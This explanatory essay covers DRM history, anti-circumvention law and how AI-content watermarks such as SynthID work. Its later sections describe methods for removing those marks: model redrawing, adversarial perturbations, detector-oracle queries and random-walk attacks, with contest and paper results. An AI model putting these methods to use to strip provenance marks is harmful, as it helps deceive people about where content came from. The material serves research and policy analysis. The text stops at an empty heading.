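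On 31 October 2005 Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert who had found XCP on his own computer, published an analysis of it. XCP altered Windows to hide XCP's files from the user. Software that hides itself this way is called a rootkit, and most people who write rootkits want to conceal something malicious. XCP also ran constantly, slowed the computer down and had no uninstaller. Deleting it clumsily could stop Windows from recognising the computer's disc drives.

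Anyone could use XCP to hide their own files. Some people used it to cheat in online games, and on 10 November a virus appeared that used it to evade antivirus programs. Sony BMG's first removal tool only made the hidden files visible, and it also installed more software and opened a new security hole. The uninstaller for MediaMax let outsiders take control of the computer. XCP also appears to have contained code from free software, including an MP3 encoder, in breach of that software's licences, so the copy protection itself probably infringed copyright.

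By the middle of November Sony BMG was recalling unsold XCP discs and offering to exchange those already sold. Texas and groups of customers sued, and by the end of the year the company had reached a tentative settlement with the customers. Stewart Baker, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the company, "it's your intellectual property—it's not your computer." In January 2007 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, announced its own settlement. Sony BMG had to pay customers up to $150 each for damage caused by trying to remove the software, print any copying limits on the packaging, and get permission before installing anything. The company suspended copy protection on CDs in early 2007.

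XCP affected only people who put the CD in a computer, and most of them had paid for it. People who downloaded the same album from a file-sharing network got MP3s without XCP. One buyer whose computer the software didn't affect, such as a Mac owner, was enough to supply all the downloaders. Sony BMG therefore made the pirated copy safer than the CD in at least one respect, which would be hard to justify even if the protection had worked.

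### Album sales after the labels gave up

Record companies also protected the songs they sold as downloads, which played only on approved software and devices. Between 2007 and 2009, the four major labels each removed this protection from their whole catalogue, at different times. Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used the differences in timing as a natural experiment.

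Online music was growing quickly in those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of dropping protection. Because the labels dropped it on different dates, sales at a label that had dropped it can be compared with sales at one that had not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monthly sales of one label's albums rise from 100 to 121 after it drops protection, while sales at a label that still has protection rise from 100 to 110. Without the change, the first label's sales would probably have risen to roughly 110 too. They are 10% higher than that (121 ÷ 110), which is the estimated effect of dropping protection.

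The real data covered 5,864 albums by 634 artists, according to Boing Boing's *Study shows removing DRM increased music sales*, and the analysis allowed for release dates, genre and regular variations in sales over time. Copyright Evidence's *Zhang (2012)* describes the figures as monthly digital sales and sales in traditional shops from January 1992 to June 2012.

Digital sales rose by 10% when a label dropped protection. Zhang reported in the September 2014 version of the paper that lower-selling albums gained about 30%, while the top sellers gained nothing. A plausible explanation is that sharing advertises music that few people have heard of, and a famous album doesn't need advertising. Some people may also have been more willing to buy a song that would play on any device they owned.

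The result is weaker because the labels chose when to drop protection. If a label did so as part of a deal that also brought new shops or different prices, the 10% increase includes the effects of those changes. Some of the extra downloads may also have replaced CDs. But the result makes it very unlikely that protection was supporting digital sales.

Volckmann found that protection raised revenue from PC games, and Zhang found that it lowered sales of music downloads. Both are probably right. Until somebody cracks a Denuvo game, there may be no free copy anywhere, so a player who wants it right away has to pay. Free copies of the major labels' music were already widespread before the first protected download went on sale, because the CDs were unencrypted. Protecting the downloads could not remove those copies and only made the paid version worse. Protection seems worthwhile only while every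 available copy is protected.

### Why delay does little for AI marks

Crackers normally get a finished game on its release day, when customers can first buy it. Each week they take to break the protection gives the publisher another week of sales at full price. The leaked *Black Flag* remake was an exception, because the crackers had finished before the first official customer could play.

Slowing the removal of a watermark doesn't protect the public from a false picture the way delaying a crack protects a game's sales. A game earns most of its money within weeks, and a fake photograph of an explosion near a government building could do most of its harm within hours. But the person who made the photograph has it before anyone else and can remove the mark before publishing, whether that takes a minute or a week, so the public never sees a marked version. Once a working removal tool exists,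 making it slower only inconveniences the faker.

A new watermark helps for a while, because some time will pass before anyone outside the provider has a tool to remove it. A provider might change its mark shortly before an election for that reason. Publishers that use Denuvo get a new delay like this with each game, at least against full cracks. But a tool that strips one generator's watermark would end the protection for all of that generator's new pictures at once, much as the 2025 bypass did for Denuvo's games.

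Volckmann's figures also show that even a game cracked in its release week kept about 80% of its revenue. That reassuring result does not carry over to AI marks, because a bought game is a better product than a cracked one, while the owner of an AI picture may give up nothing by removing its mark. Corsetti notes that online features may not work in a cracked game and that some players won't risk the legal consequences.

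Most owners of AI pictures, though, have no reason to remove a mark they can't see. An invisible watermark installs nothing on their computers and doesn't stop them from opening a file, so they have far less to complain about than Sony BMG's customers did, although some lawful users of marked text did complain in August 2026. The CD case suggests that marks should stay unobtrusive, because a mark that causes trouble for honest users gives them a reason to look for the same removal tools that fakers use.

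## Laws against circumvention, from the 1996 WIPO treaties to AI marks

Most modern laws against defeating copy protection go back to a treaty adopted in Geneva in December 1996. Until then, courts mainly asked whether someone had copied a work unlawfully, and how they had got past the protection rarely mattered. When the Senate considered a US version of the ban in 1998, it noted that no law had ever prohibited the act of circumvention, according to *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024), a D.C. Circuit ruling on whether the American ban violates free speech.

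The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright and patents, administers the treaty. The treaty has one article on technical locks and another on information attached to a work. A companion treaty for performers and record producers has matching articles.

### Locks and information

Article 11 of WIPO's Copyright Treaty requires countries to provide "effective legal remedies" against defeating the technical measures that authors use to restrict what people do with their works. Article 12 protects "rights management information", which identifies a work, its author, its owner or the terms of its use. Countries must act against people who remove or alter this information, or who distribute works knowing that somebody has removed it.

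The United States put the two articles into sections 1201 and 1202 of its copyright law in 1998, and the EU put them into Articles 6 and 7 of a 2001 directive. They differ in ways that matter for AI marks:

| | Protection measures | Rights information |
|---|---|---|
| WIPO treaty | Article 11 | Article 12 |
| United States | Section 1201 | Section 1202 |
| European Union | Article 6 | Article 7 |
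| Must the act help or hide copyright infringement? | No, in most American courts | Yes, and the person must know or have reason to know it |
| Ban on supplying tools | Yes, in the US and EU | None |
| American statutory damages | $200 to $2,500 per act or device | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |

The treaty does not mention tools. American and European legislators added bans on circumvention tools, but only on those for breaking locks. Under *17 U.S.C. § 1201*, a tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if its seller markets it for circumvention. The European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) uses nearly the same tests and also covers possessing such tools for commercial purposes.

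Section 1201 does not require manufacturers to build devices that respond to any particular protection measure. A media player can therefore ignore a "do not copy" watermark without breaking the law, and Congress had to write a separate subsection to make videotape recorders respond to Macrovision.

The rule on information requires more proof of intent. Under *17 U.S.C. § 1202*, someone who removes a credit is liable only if they do so intentionally and know that the removal will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. In a civil case, reasonable grounds to know are enough. *Copyright News* describes a typical dispute, which Gregory Mango won after a BuzzFeed reporter used his photograph without permission and replaced his name in the credit with a law firm's. Someone who licensed the picture and cropped out the credit to fit a page would probably not be liable, because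 the cropping would neither help nor hide an infringement.

### Why these rules mostly miss AI marks

A provenance mark doesn't stop anyone from opening or copying a file, so it isn't a protection measure under either American or European law. Removing one is much closer to removing a photographer's credit. But the rules on rights information don't cover most AI marks, for two reasons.

One problem is that the definition of rights management information covers a picture's title, author, owner and licence terms, but not the name of the AI system that made it. American copyright also requires a human author, so a picture made entirely by AI may have no owner whose rights anyone could infringe.

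The other is intent. A student who strips the watermark from an AI-written essay wants to deceive a teacher, and a fraudster who strips one from a fake video wants to take someone's money. Neither is trying to hide copyright infringement, so neither has the intent that section 1202 or Article 7 requires.

Some overlap remains, because Content Credentials can name a photographer as well as record an AI edit. Someone who deletes that record to reuse the photograph without paying may break the existing law, though the AI part of the record is irrelevant to the case.

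A legislature that wants to ban the removal of AI marks therefore has to write a new rule. It could adapt Article 12 by replacing "infringement" with "deception", so that removing a mark is illegal only if the person knows it will mislead somebody about where the content came from. To reach the people who write removal tools, it would also have to ban the tools, as the law on digital locks does, and that ban has been in use long enough to judge its effects.

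### Three companies that sold copying software

ElcomSoft, a Russian software company, sold a program that removed the protection from Adobe's electronic books. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, the program's lead engineer, at a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, as EFF recounted. Programmers protested, and Adobe withdrew its support for the case against him. *Verdict's in* (McCullagh, 2002) reports that prosecutors set aside the charges against Sklyarov in return for his testimony and prosecuted ElcomSoft on five counts.

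Everyone agreed that ElcomSoft had sold a tool for defeating protection. But the charges were criminal, and the judge told the jurors they could convict only if the company's representatives knew they were breaking the law and intended to. The jury acquitted on every count in December 2002. In remarks forwarded in *ElcomSoft verdict* (Reinhold, 2002), the foreman said jurors had trouble accepting that a buyer of Adobe's e-books had "no rights at all".

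ElcomSoft did not put the program back on sale, according to *Russian software firm found innocent in copyright violation trial* (Porterfield, 2002). *ElcomSoft gets off* (2002), a commentary on a Linux news site, argued that the acquittal would not reassure other companies, because they had seen that selling such a tool could lead to arrests and an expensive trial even if they won.

The American company 321 Studios, which made popular programs for copying DVDs, went to court in 2002 to ask for a ruling that one of them was legal. Seven film studios countersued, and in February 2004 Judge Susan Illston barred 321 from selling the software. The company had argued that its customers were entitled to back up discs they owned. Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. District Court Enjoins 321 Studios* (2004) explains that Illston held the customers' rights irrelevant because the question was whether 321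 sold a product designed to get past CSS. Only part of the software needed to have that purpose.

321 appealed, but it could sell only crippled versions of its main product and ran out of money. *DVD XCopy Maker Shuts Doors* (Metz, 2004) reports that the company closed that August. Reuters reported that 321's founders also agreed to a payment that the studios' trade body called substantial.

RealNetworks was much larger and tried to be more careful. It held a CSS licence and in September 2008 launched RealDVD, a program it presented as a legitimate way for people to store films they owned. A court stopped sales after four days, and another order extended the ban in August 2009. The judge held that fair use, the American rule allowing some copying without permission, was no defence to the circumvention claims, as Loeb & Loeb's *RealNetworks, Inc. et al. v. DVD Copy Control Association* (2010)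 records.

RealNetworks settled for $4.5 million in March 2010. About 2,700 people had bought RealDVD, so the settlement came to roughly $1,700 per copy sold. Statutory damages on 2,700 copies could have ranged from $540,000 to $6.75 million. Fritz (2010) noted in *RealDVD copying software dies in $4.5-million settlement* that illegal programs doing the same thing were still plentiful online.

### Code without a company behind it

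The law was effective against sellers who had to take payment and ship goods, because they were easier to find. American courts also convicted people who sold counterfeit cards for watching satellite television and chips for playing pirated games on consoles.

It had far less effect on the code. Adams, in *US Court Rules 321 Studios DVD Duplication Software Contravenes DMCA*, suggested that the studios' victory over 321 might be hollow because the court had acknowledged that the keys and the algorithm for decrypting DVDs were widely available online. DeCSS had also remained available despite the injunction in *Universal v. Corley*. In games, Denuvo's 2026 lawsuit apparently drove out one cracking group but did not stop the anonymous cracker it was aimed at.

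The largest effect of these laws may have been to keep companies from offering copying tools. Apple's iTunes, for example, copied a music CD to a computer in a few clicks but never offered to copy a film from a DVD. A household that wanted to copy its films had to look for a program it didn't know, from a source it didn't know, which is a real obstacle for someone with only a casual interest in removing protection but a trivial one for anybody determined.

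It is unclear how much copying the law prevented, because the film studios also had encryption and, later, convenient streaming services, and no source separates the effects of the three. The record suggests that a tool ban can keep a tool out of shops and mainstream software, but no ban has ever made a popular tool unavailable.

### What the law did to researchers

Congress foresaw some of the harm to legitimate work. Section 1201 contains exceptions, with strict conditions, for encryption research, security testing, making programs work together, and disabling measures that secretly collect personal information. An encryption researcher must first make a good-faith effort to get permission, and a court will consider whether the results were published in a way that helps infringers. A security tester needs authorisation from the owner of the computer system. Researchers and testers may make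 the tools they need and, within limits, share them.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also exempt particular uses. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) announced that the Librarian had adopted all of the more than two dozen exemptions recommended by the Register of Copyrights. Unlike the research exceptions in the statute, these exemptions apply only to the act of circumvention, so they let a person break a lock but give them no right to provide anyone else with a program for doing it.

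Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who looks for security flaws in widely used systems, asked for a broad exemption in 2015 but got one he considered too narrow. He sued in 2016, saying that fear of liability had led him to avoid certain devices and discouraged him from telling others about flaws. He got the exemption he wanted in 2018. His co-plaintiff, the inventor Andrew Huang, never got an exemption for a device that would have let people record and edit protected video streams.

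EFF, which represented them, argued that the ban suppresses so much lawful expression and research that the whole provision is invalid. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in August 2024. It held that section 1201 regulates conduct, and it accepted the government's comparison of circumvention tools with lock picks for breaking into bookshops. It also doubted that the exemptions chill speech, since a published exemption gives people more certainty than a fair-use defence they can test only at trial. That is a fair point about people who already have an exemption, but Green waited three years for his, and in the music industry's dispute with Edward Felten a single letter stopped a talk.

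The same law affects AI researchers. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to get around access controls on generative AI services to study their biases and share the methods. The Copyright Office recommended refusal, calling the research important but suggesting that Congress and other agencies were better placed to address it, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). But the Office also made clear that common AI research techniques do not, on their own, breach section 1201, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out.

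### Who may not remove an AI mark

The rules on removing AI marks vary widely, and most of them bind companies:

| Rule | Who may not remove marks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Nobody, expressly | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories and, through their terms of use, their users | Voluntary |
| China's labelling measures | Anyone acting "maliciously" | In force since 1 September 2025 |
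| California's AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Platform duties start in January 2027 |
| India's amended IT Rules | Online services that let people make or alter synthetic content | In force since 20 February 2026 |
| US COPIED Act | Anyone furthering a deceptive commercial practice, and large platforms | Still a bill |

The EU's closest equivalent to a ban on removing marks is Measure 1.2 of the Code, drafted by Bontcheva and colleagues. Signatories must include in their terms or documentation "a prohibition of the intentional removal of or tampering with metadata markings", with exceptions for purposes such as research and security audits. They must also try to preserve metadata already on input files. The Code acknowledges that nobody can guarantee downstream compliance.

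The prohibition the Code requires covers only metadata, so signatories need not forbid users from removing the watermark in a chat reply, even though it is the reply's only mark. Providers of open-source systems need only use the documentation to alert users to good practice. A stricter rule would conflict with licences that let people change the software freely.

A second commitment in Measure 1.2 does cover watermarks. Signatories may not sell, supply or advertise "tools whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings". This resembles copyright law's ban on circumvention tools, but it binds only companies that choose to sign, and few developers of removal tools are likely to do so.

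In August 2026, Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, released a tool that removes the watermark from text written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That month, Lilian Edwards, a scholar of internet law, argued in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026) that a third party who writes such a tool does not breach the AI Act, because the Act puts its marking duties on providers. She also thinks the tool does not put Anthropic in breach, because the Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible.

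That leaves contracts and other laws. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures", which Edwards thinks could cover watermark removal. But Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University told Business Insider that the terms don't appear to bar anyone from making or sharing removal tools, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*. The company does prohibit users from passing off its model's output as human work, so someone who removes the mark to deceive people is in a weaker position than the tool's developer. Anthropic could in theory suspend accounts or sue, but Edwards doubts it would want the bad publicity of suing Meyer. A developer who has never opened an account may also have no contract to break.

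Edwards also considers section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which makes it a crime to supply tools likely to be used for hacking. She concludes that removing a watermark is probably not hacking and that prosecutors would struggle to prove the necessary intent.

Dmitri Roussinov of the University of Strathclyde told Business Insider that a remover using AI to rewrite text may itself be a generative AI system, in which case its provider might have to mark the new output. But the European Commission's guidelines apply the duty to rewrites that change style, structure and meaning. A good remover preserves the meaning, so the duty may not cover it.

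Other parties' liability is also unsettled. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) asks who is responsible when someone strips the mark from a deepfake and spreads it: the provider whose mark failed or the platform that carried the deepfake. Neither the Act nor the Code is clear on this.

#### China's wider ban

China's measures go furthest. They prohibit organisations and individuals from maliciously deleting, tampering with, forging or concealing the required labels, or supplying tools or services that help others do so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*. The measures combine an intent requirement, as in Article 12, with a ban on tools like the one for locks. "Maliciously" is a looser test than copyright law's and gives the authorities wide discretion.

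The Chinese enforcement figures concern missing labels. In February 2026 regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, some of which involved invented events or impersonation of public figures (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026). Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) describes this as the first major action disclosed under the labelling rules. In April regulators also punished three platforms, with measures including warnings and orders to correct their practices (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026). A machine-written summary in the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a total of more than 98,000 accounts, which may include those announced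 in February.

None of these figures counts people punished for removing a label or supplying a removal tool. A regulator that can penalise an account for posting unlabelled AI content doesn't have to prove who removed the label, or why, but it needs another way to tell that the content came from an AI system, and platforms that will close accounts when told to. The figures show that China can punish unlabelled posts in large numbers, but they are not evidence that its ban on removal tools works.

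#### California, India and the COPIED Act

California's law works through licences and platforms. A provider that licenses its AI system to another company must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the system's ability to add hidden marks. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation could be a serious threat to a business that depends on the provider's servers, but much less of a threat to someone who has already downloaded a model.

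From 2027, large platforms in California must also avoid knowingly stripping provenance data from users' uploads, where technically feasible. Edwards notes that the law has no criminal provisions for individual developers such as Meyer.

India's 2026 amendments take a similar approach. Services that let people create or alter synthetic content must label it and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism. They must not enable users to remove or suppress the label or the provenance mechanism. The duty falls on the service, so it does not directly cover a person who deletes the metadata on a home computer.

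The COPIED Act, which US senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would apply to individuals. It would forbid anyone to knowingly remove or alter provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. That test fits a seller who passes off AI pictures as photographs. It probably would not cover a student who removes the mark from an AI-written essay, or a person who spreads a false picture for political reasons and sells nothing.

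### For and against a general ban

Supporters of a ban on removing AI marks can point to 321 Studios and RealNetworks. A ban would give app stores, payment companies and advertisers a reason to drop removal tools, so casual removers would find fewer of them. It would also give victims and regulators a simpler case against people who profit from deception. Edwards expects consumer protection authorities to treat the use of a removal tool as strong evidence even without a ban.

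People often remove marks for innocent reasons. Pasting text into a plain editor deletes its metadata, and so does taking a screenshot. Edwards strips the metadata from Word documents whenever she prepares them for posting online. A ban on removing marks without an intent requirement would make most computer users lawbreakers.

Privacy is a better reason than convenience for removing metadata. In *Digital Rights Management (DRM) doesn't work*, a critique of a draft of California's platform rules, Muffett argues that details about a device or a piece of software can identify a person when combined. The draft covered messaging services, and Muffett feared it would force apps such as Signal, which shrinks pictures before sending them, to break the law or carry data their developers had chosen to leave out. Copyright law already allows people to disable some measures that secretly collect personal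 information, and a law on AI marks would need an exception at least as broad.

Some people also have a legitimate objection to what readers will infer from a mark. Claude's watermark indicates only that Claude may have processed a text. A novelist who used Claude to check a few paragraphs may reasonably fear that readers will think a machine wrote the whole book. Edwards advises such writers to avoid the tool, which is practical but harsh on those who learn about the mark too late. If they remove the mark, they correct a likely misunderstanding, whereas someone who generated the whole book would mislead readers by removing it. A law could distinguish the two cases only by considering what the person meant readers to believe.

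Researchers would need protection from the start. Providers have to know whether their marks survive an attack, and outsiders can test that only by writing software that removes them. The exemptions granted by the Librarian of Congress cover the act of circumvention but not the tools. A similar exemption here would let researchers break a watermark but not publish the code others need to check the result. Section 1201's exceptions for encryption research and security testing are a better model because they also cover tools. Measure 1.2 also makes an exception for research and security audits, but only for metadata.

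Circumvention tools are also hard to define, because paraphrasing programs, noise filters and image resizers all weaken watermarks but also have everyday uses. The three tests in copyright law are a workable answer, since they would cover a product sold as an "AI watermark remover" but not an ordinary photo editor. Sellers could rename the product a "text humaniser", and courts would then have to decide what it was mainly for. Judge Illston did not find that difficult with DVD software, but CSS decryption had few other commercial uses, unlike paraphrasing.

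This record supports a narrow ban better than a general one. The narrow ban would forbid selling or advertising tools for removing marks, and removing marks with intent to deceive. It would achieve most of what the copyright cases show a law can do, with less harm to privacy and research. But it would do little about a free program that an anonymous developer posts from abroad, or about a fraudster who uses a generator that never adds a mark. Much of the deception it punished would already be illegal as fraud.

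## Image watermarks: SynthID and the tests of whether marks can be removed or forged

The law can do little about an anonymous removal tool, so much depends on how hard a watermark is to remove. Google DeepMind's SynthID is one of the best-documented watermarks in wide use. *SynthID-Image*, by its designers Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), explains how the image version works and which attacks worry them.

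### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID uses two neural networks. The *encoder* takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical one with a faint pattern added. The *decoder* takes any picture and returns a score, which is higher the more the picture looks marked. In the simple watermark that an oracle attack defeats pixel by pixel, a designer picks one fixed pattern. SynthID's pattern depends on the picture, and the two networks learn it together:

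1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. Software alters the marked picture and an unmarked one at random, for example by cropping or compressing them.
3. The decoder scores both.
4. The training process adjusts the networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, while keeping the marked picture close to the original.

In symbols, take a picture *x*, an encoder *f*, a decoder *g* and a random alteration *t*. Training looks for the *f* and *g* that minimise the average of

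error(*g*(*t*(*f*(*x*))), "marked") + error(*g*(*t*(*x*)), "unmarked")

on the condition that the visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*) stays below a limit, ε. A larger ε allows a stronger pattern, which survives more damage but is easier to see. The mark also carries a *payload*, a hidden number that can show which company's system made the picture. SynthID-O, the version for outside companies, fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. A longer payload makes the mark either more visible or easier to destroy.

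Other watermarking methods add the mark during generation. *Reject and Report* (2026) explains that they usually write it into the random noise from which an image generator starts, so they don't have to alter the finished picture. Google chose to mark finished pictures because the same encoder then works with every generator, including future ones, and one detector can cover them all.

The drawback of this choice is that the encoder changes every picture it marks. The designers compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, aiming to pick the marked one correctly only 40 to 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. They also showed outside raters one picture at a time and asked them to look for flaws. SynthID-O added fewer visible flaws than any rival watermark in the comparison.

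Logos, black-and-white pictures and nearly uniform images are the hardest to mark, because they have few places to hide a pattern. Gowal and colleagues say a provider can leave such pictures unmarked. Article 50(2) has no exception for them, so a provider that did this in Europe would presumably have to argue that marking them was not technically feasible.

### False alarms at scale

The provider sets a threshold for the decoder's score, above which a picture counts as marked. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms on unmarked pictures, but the detector then misses more marked pictures that have been damaged.

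If the provider sets the detector's false positive rate at one in a million and people check a billion unmarked images, the detector will wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. At a rate of 0.1%, which researchers often use in tests, it would flag about a million. A billion checks is realistic, because Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run on most of the content that people share online.

Such a low rate also takes a lot of data to establish. One method they describe compares a new picture with a reserve of *n* pictures known to be unmarked:

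*p* = (1 + number of reserve pictures scoring at least as high) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The detector reports a mark if *p* is at or below the chosen false positive rate. With 9,999 reserve pictures, *p* cannot be lower than one in 10,000, so a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 reserve pictures. The same method lets a detector give no result when the evidence is unclear, which is probably the right outcome for a badly damaged picture.

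### One detector for several companies

Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, after limiting it to selected testers for more than a year. The detector checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, according to Simons (2026), *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Apple's models will follow "soon", according to Romero (2026), *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models*. Google counts more than 180 billion marked items, according to gen-ai.news (2026), *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*. A year earlier, Gowal and colleagues reported over ten billion marked images and video frames, though the two counts may not cover the same things.

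These companies reached more agreement than the members of the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) ever did, because they adopted one supplier's technology instead of designing a common mark by committee. They also share its weaknesses, since a tool that removes SynthID could work on pictures from all of them. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but a new encoder doesn't protect pictures already in circulation. The makers of Blu-ray's encryption had the same problem with discs already sold.

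Google bars bulk queries to the public detector, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. This limit should slow an oracle attack, but Google would lose that protection if the detector ran on people's own devices, as the European Commission would prefer. Gowal and colleagues warn that removing the watermark becomes particularly easy once the encoder or decoder is openly available.

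### Compression, cropping and screenshots

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and seven versions of rival watermarks on 10,000 photographs, using 30 common alterations in six categories. They set every detector to an average false positive rate of 0.1% over the harshest alterations. The table gives the share of marked photographs that each detector still recognised. WAM, from Meta, was the strongest rival overall, and StegaStamp is an older research watermark.

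| Alteration | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Changes of shape or position, such as cropping and rotation | 99.98% | 84.34% | about 25% |
| Several alterations together | 99.96% | 96.08% | about 50% |
| Several together, at their harshest | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 27% |
| All 30, at their harshest | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 67% |

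StegaStamp's results show why a single robustness figure can be misleading. Its mark was the most visible in the test and survived every loss of quality, but it usually did not survive cropping or rotating the picture.

According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), one of SynthID's stated aims is to survive screenshots. The Google test had no separate category for screenshots or for filming a screen. A screenshot mostly resizes and recompresses a picture, so a mark that survives those changes has a good chance of surviving a screenshot.

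Google was testing its own product, and at a lenient threshold of one false alarm in a thousand. A public detector needs far fewer false alarms, so it will miss more damaged pictures than the detector did in this test. Even so, SynthID beat its rivals by a large margin. The mark will very probably still be readable after an ordinary user crops a picture, puts a filter on it and posts it.

### Deliberate removal

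People trying to remove a mark can use methods that go beyond ordinary photo editing. Some have another AI model redraw the picture, which may erase the mark's faint pattern. Others compute tiny changes meant to mislead the detector, sometimes testing them on a substitute detector they have trained themselves. Gowal and colleagues trained SynthID to resist weak versions of the redrawing attack. For other attacks, they write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make the most important ones difficult and expensive.

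There is little independent evidence on SynthID as deployed. In a test on 20 images made by Google's Imagen 3, *MarkNull* (2026) found that SynthID withstood one simpler kind of attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026) found that adding a second watermark to an image often suppressed the first, with less visible damage than earlier attacks.

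The largest public test was a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, a major meeting for AI research. Its design resembled SDMI's challenge of 2000, but the organisers avoided several of SDMI's mistakes. The details come from the contest's website, Erasing the Invisible (2024), its guide for entrants, *getting started*, and a winning team's paper, *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025):

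| | SDMI, 2000 | Erasing the Invisible, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About three weeks | About seven weeks |
| Entries | 447 | 2,722, from 298 teams |
| Material for each watermark or track | Three clips, including one song with and without its mark | 300 marked images |
| Information about the marks | None | None in one track, the type of watermark in the other |
| Feedback | Pass or fail, with no reason | Scores based on removal and image quality |
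| Judges of quality | Listeners with exceptional hearing | Software, then human judges for the final ranking |
| Prize | $10,000 for each technology | $7,000 in total |
| Terms for winners | Silence about their methods | An invitation to give a talk |

The 2024 entrants had a harder task than the Princeton team in one respect, because they never saw the same picture with and without its mark. The Princeton team had used marked and unmarked copies of the same recording to defeat one of SDMI's watermarks.

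*A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, by the organisers Ding, An and colleagues, reports that the top five teams in both tracks removed the marks from, on average, at least 89% of the 300 images while keeping high visual quality. The organisers had agreed in advance to measure quality and had people check it, so nobody could dismiss the result as SDMI had dismissed Princeton's.

The figure is the best result among 298 teams working on the contest's watermarks, so it is not an estimate for SynthID. It is also an average over a fixed set of pictures. Someone who needs only one unmarked picture, and has access to a detector, can keep trying different pictures until the detector finds no mark. If each attempt independently succeeds 89% of the time, at least one of two attempts will succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.11²).

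### Watermarks in the Sand

These tests leave open whether a better design could one day resist every attack. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that none can. They call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly spoiling the output. A *weak* watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as cropping and compression. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two abilities:

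- **Judging quality.** The attacker can tell whether a new output answers the prompt at least as well as the marked one.
- **Making small changes.** The attacker can alter an output at random, with a reasonable chance of keeping its quality. Enough of these changes in a row can lead from any good output to any other.

The attacker doesn't need a key, a detector, or knowledge of which watermark the provider used. The paper calls the two abilities "oracles", but neither is the detector that an oracle attack depends on.

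The proof models the attack as a random walk on a map of every picture that would satisfy a request, such as one for a beach at sunset, with very similar pictures next to each other. The attacker starts at the marked picture and takes random steps, rejecting any that make the picture worse. After enough steps, the final picture no longer depends on which picture the attacker started with.

The secret key did not influence the steps either. The final picture is therefore no more likely to trigger the detector than any other good picture of a beach, and the chance of that is at most the false positive rate. If the rate is one in a million, the walk ends at an unmarked picture at least 999,999 times in a million. Providers need a low false positive rate to avoid accusing innocent people, but a low rate also means that almost all good pictures of a beach are unmarked.

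The theorem guarantees only about half that success rate, (1 − false positive rate) ÷ 2, because it assumes only that the walk works from outputs of at least median quality, and half of the marked outputs may fall below that. If the walk also works from poorer outputs, the rate approaches 1 − false positive rate. The amount of work depends on how many steps the walk needs. If it needs 1,000 accepted steps and half of the random changes are acceptable, the attacker has to try about 2,000 changes.

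Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this on two image watermarks. The *p*-value is the chance that an unmarked picture would look at least as marked as the one tested. The last column shows how GPT-4 compared the original and altered pictures, from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to +1 (strongly prefers the altered picture).

| Watermark | Average *p*-value before | Average *p*-value after | Judge's preference |
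|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 0.000006 | 0.059 | −0.088 |
| Invisible Watermark | 0.000018 | 0.206 | −0.138 |

After the attack, the average picture would no longer count as marked even at a very lenient 5% false positive rate, and the judge only slightly preferred the originals. Zhang and colleagues call the image results preliminary, partly because the model that altered the pictures was not much weaker than the ones that generated them. Someone with an equally good unmarked model could skip the attack and generate a new picture.

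The altered pictures had different backgrounds and object shapes from the originals. The theorem allows this, since it requires only another output of equal quality, such as a different essay that would earn the same grade. These changes don't matter to a faker who wants any convincing picture of an explosion, but one who needs a particular politician in a particular room has to reject far more steps, so the walk may take much longer or get stuck.

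### Where the argument may fail

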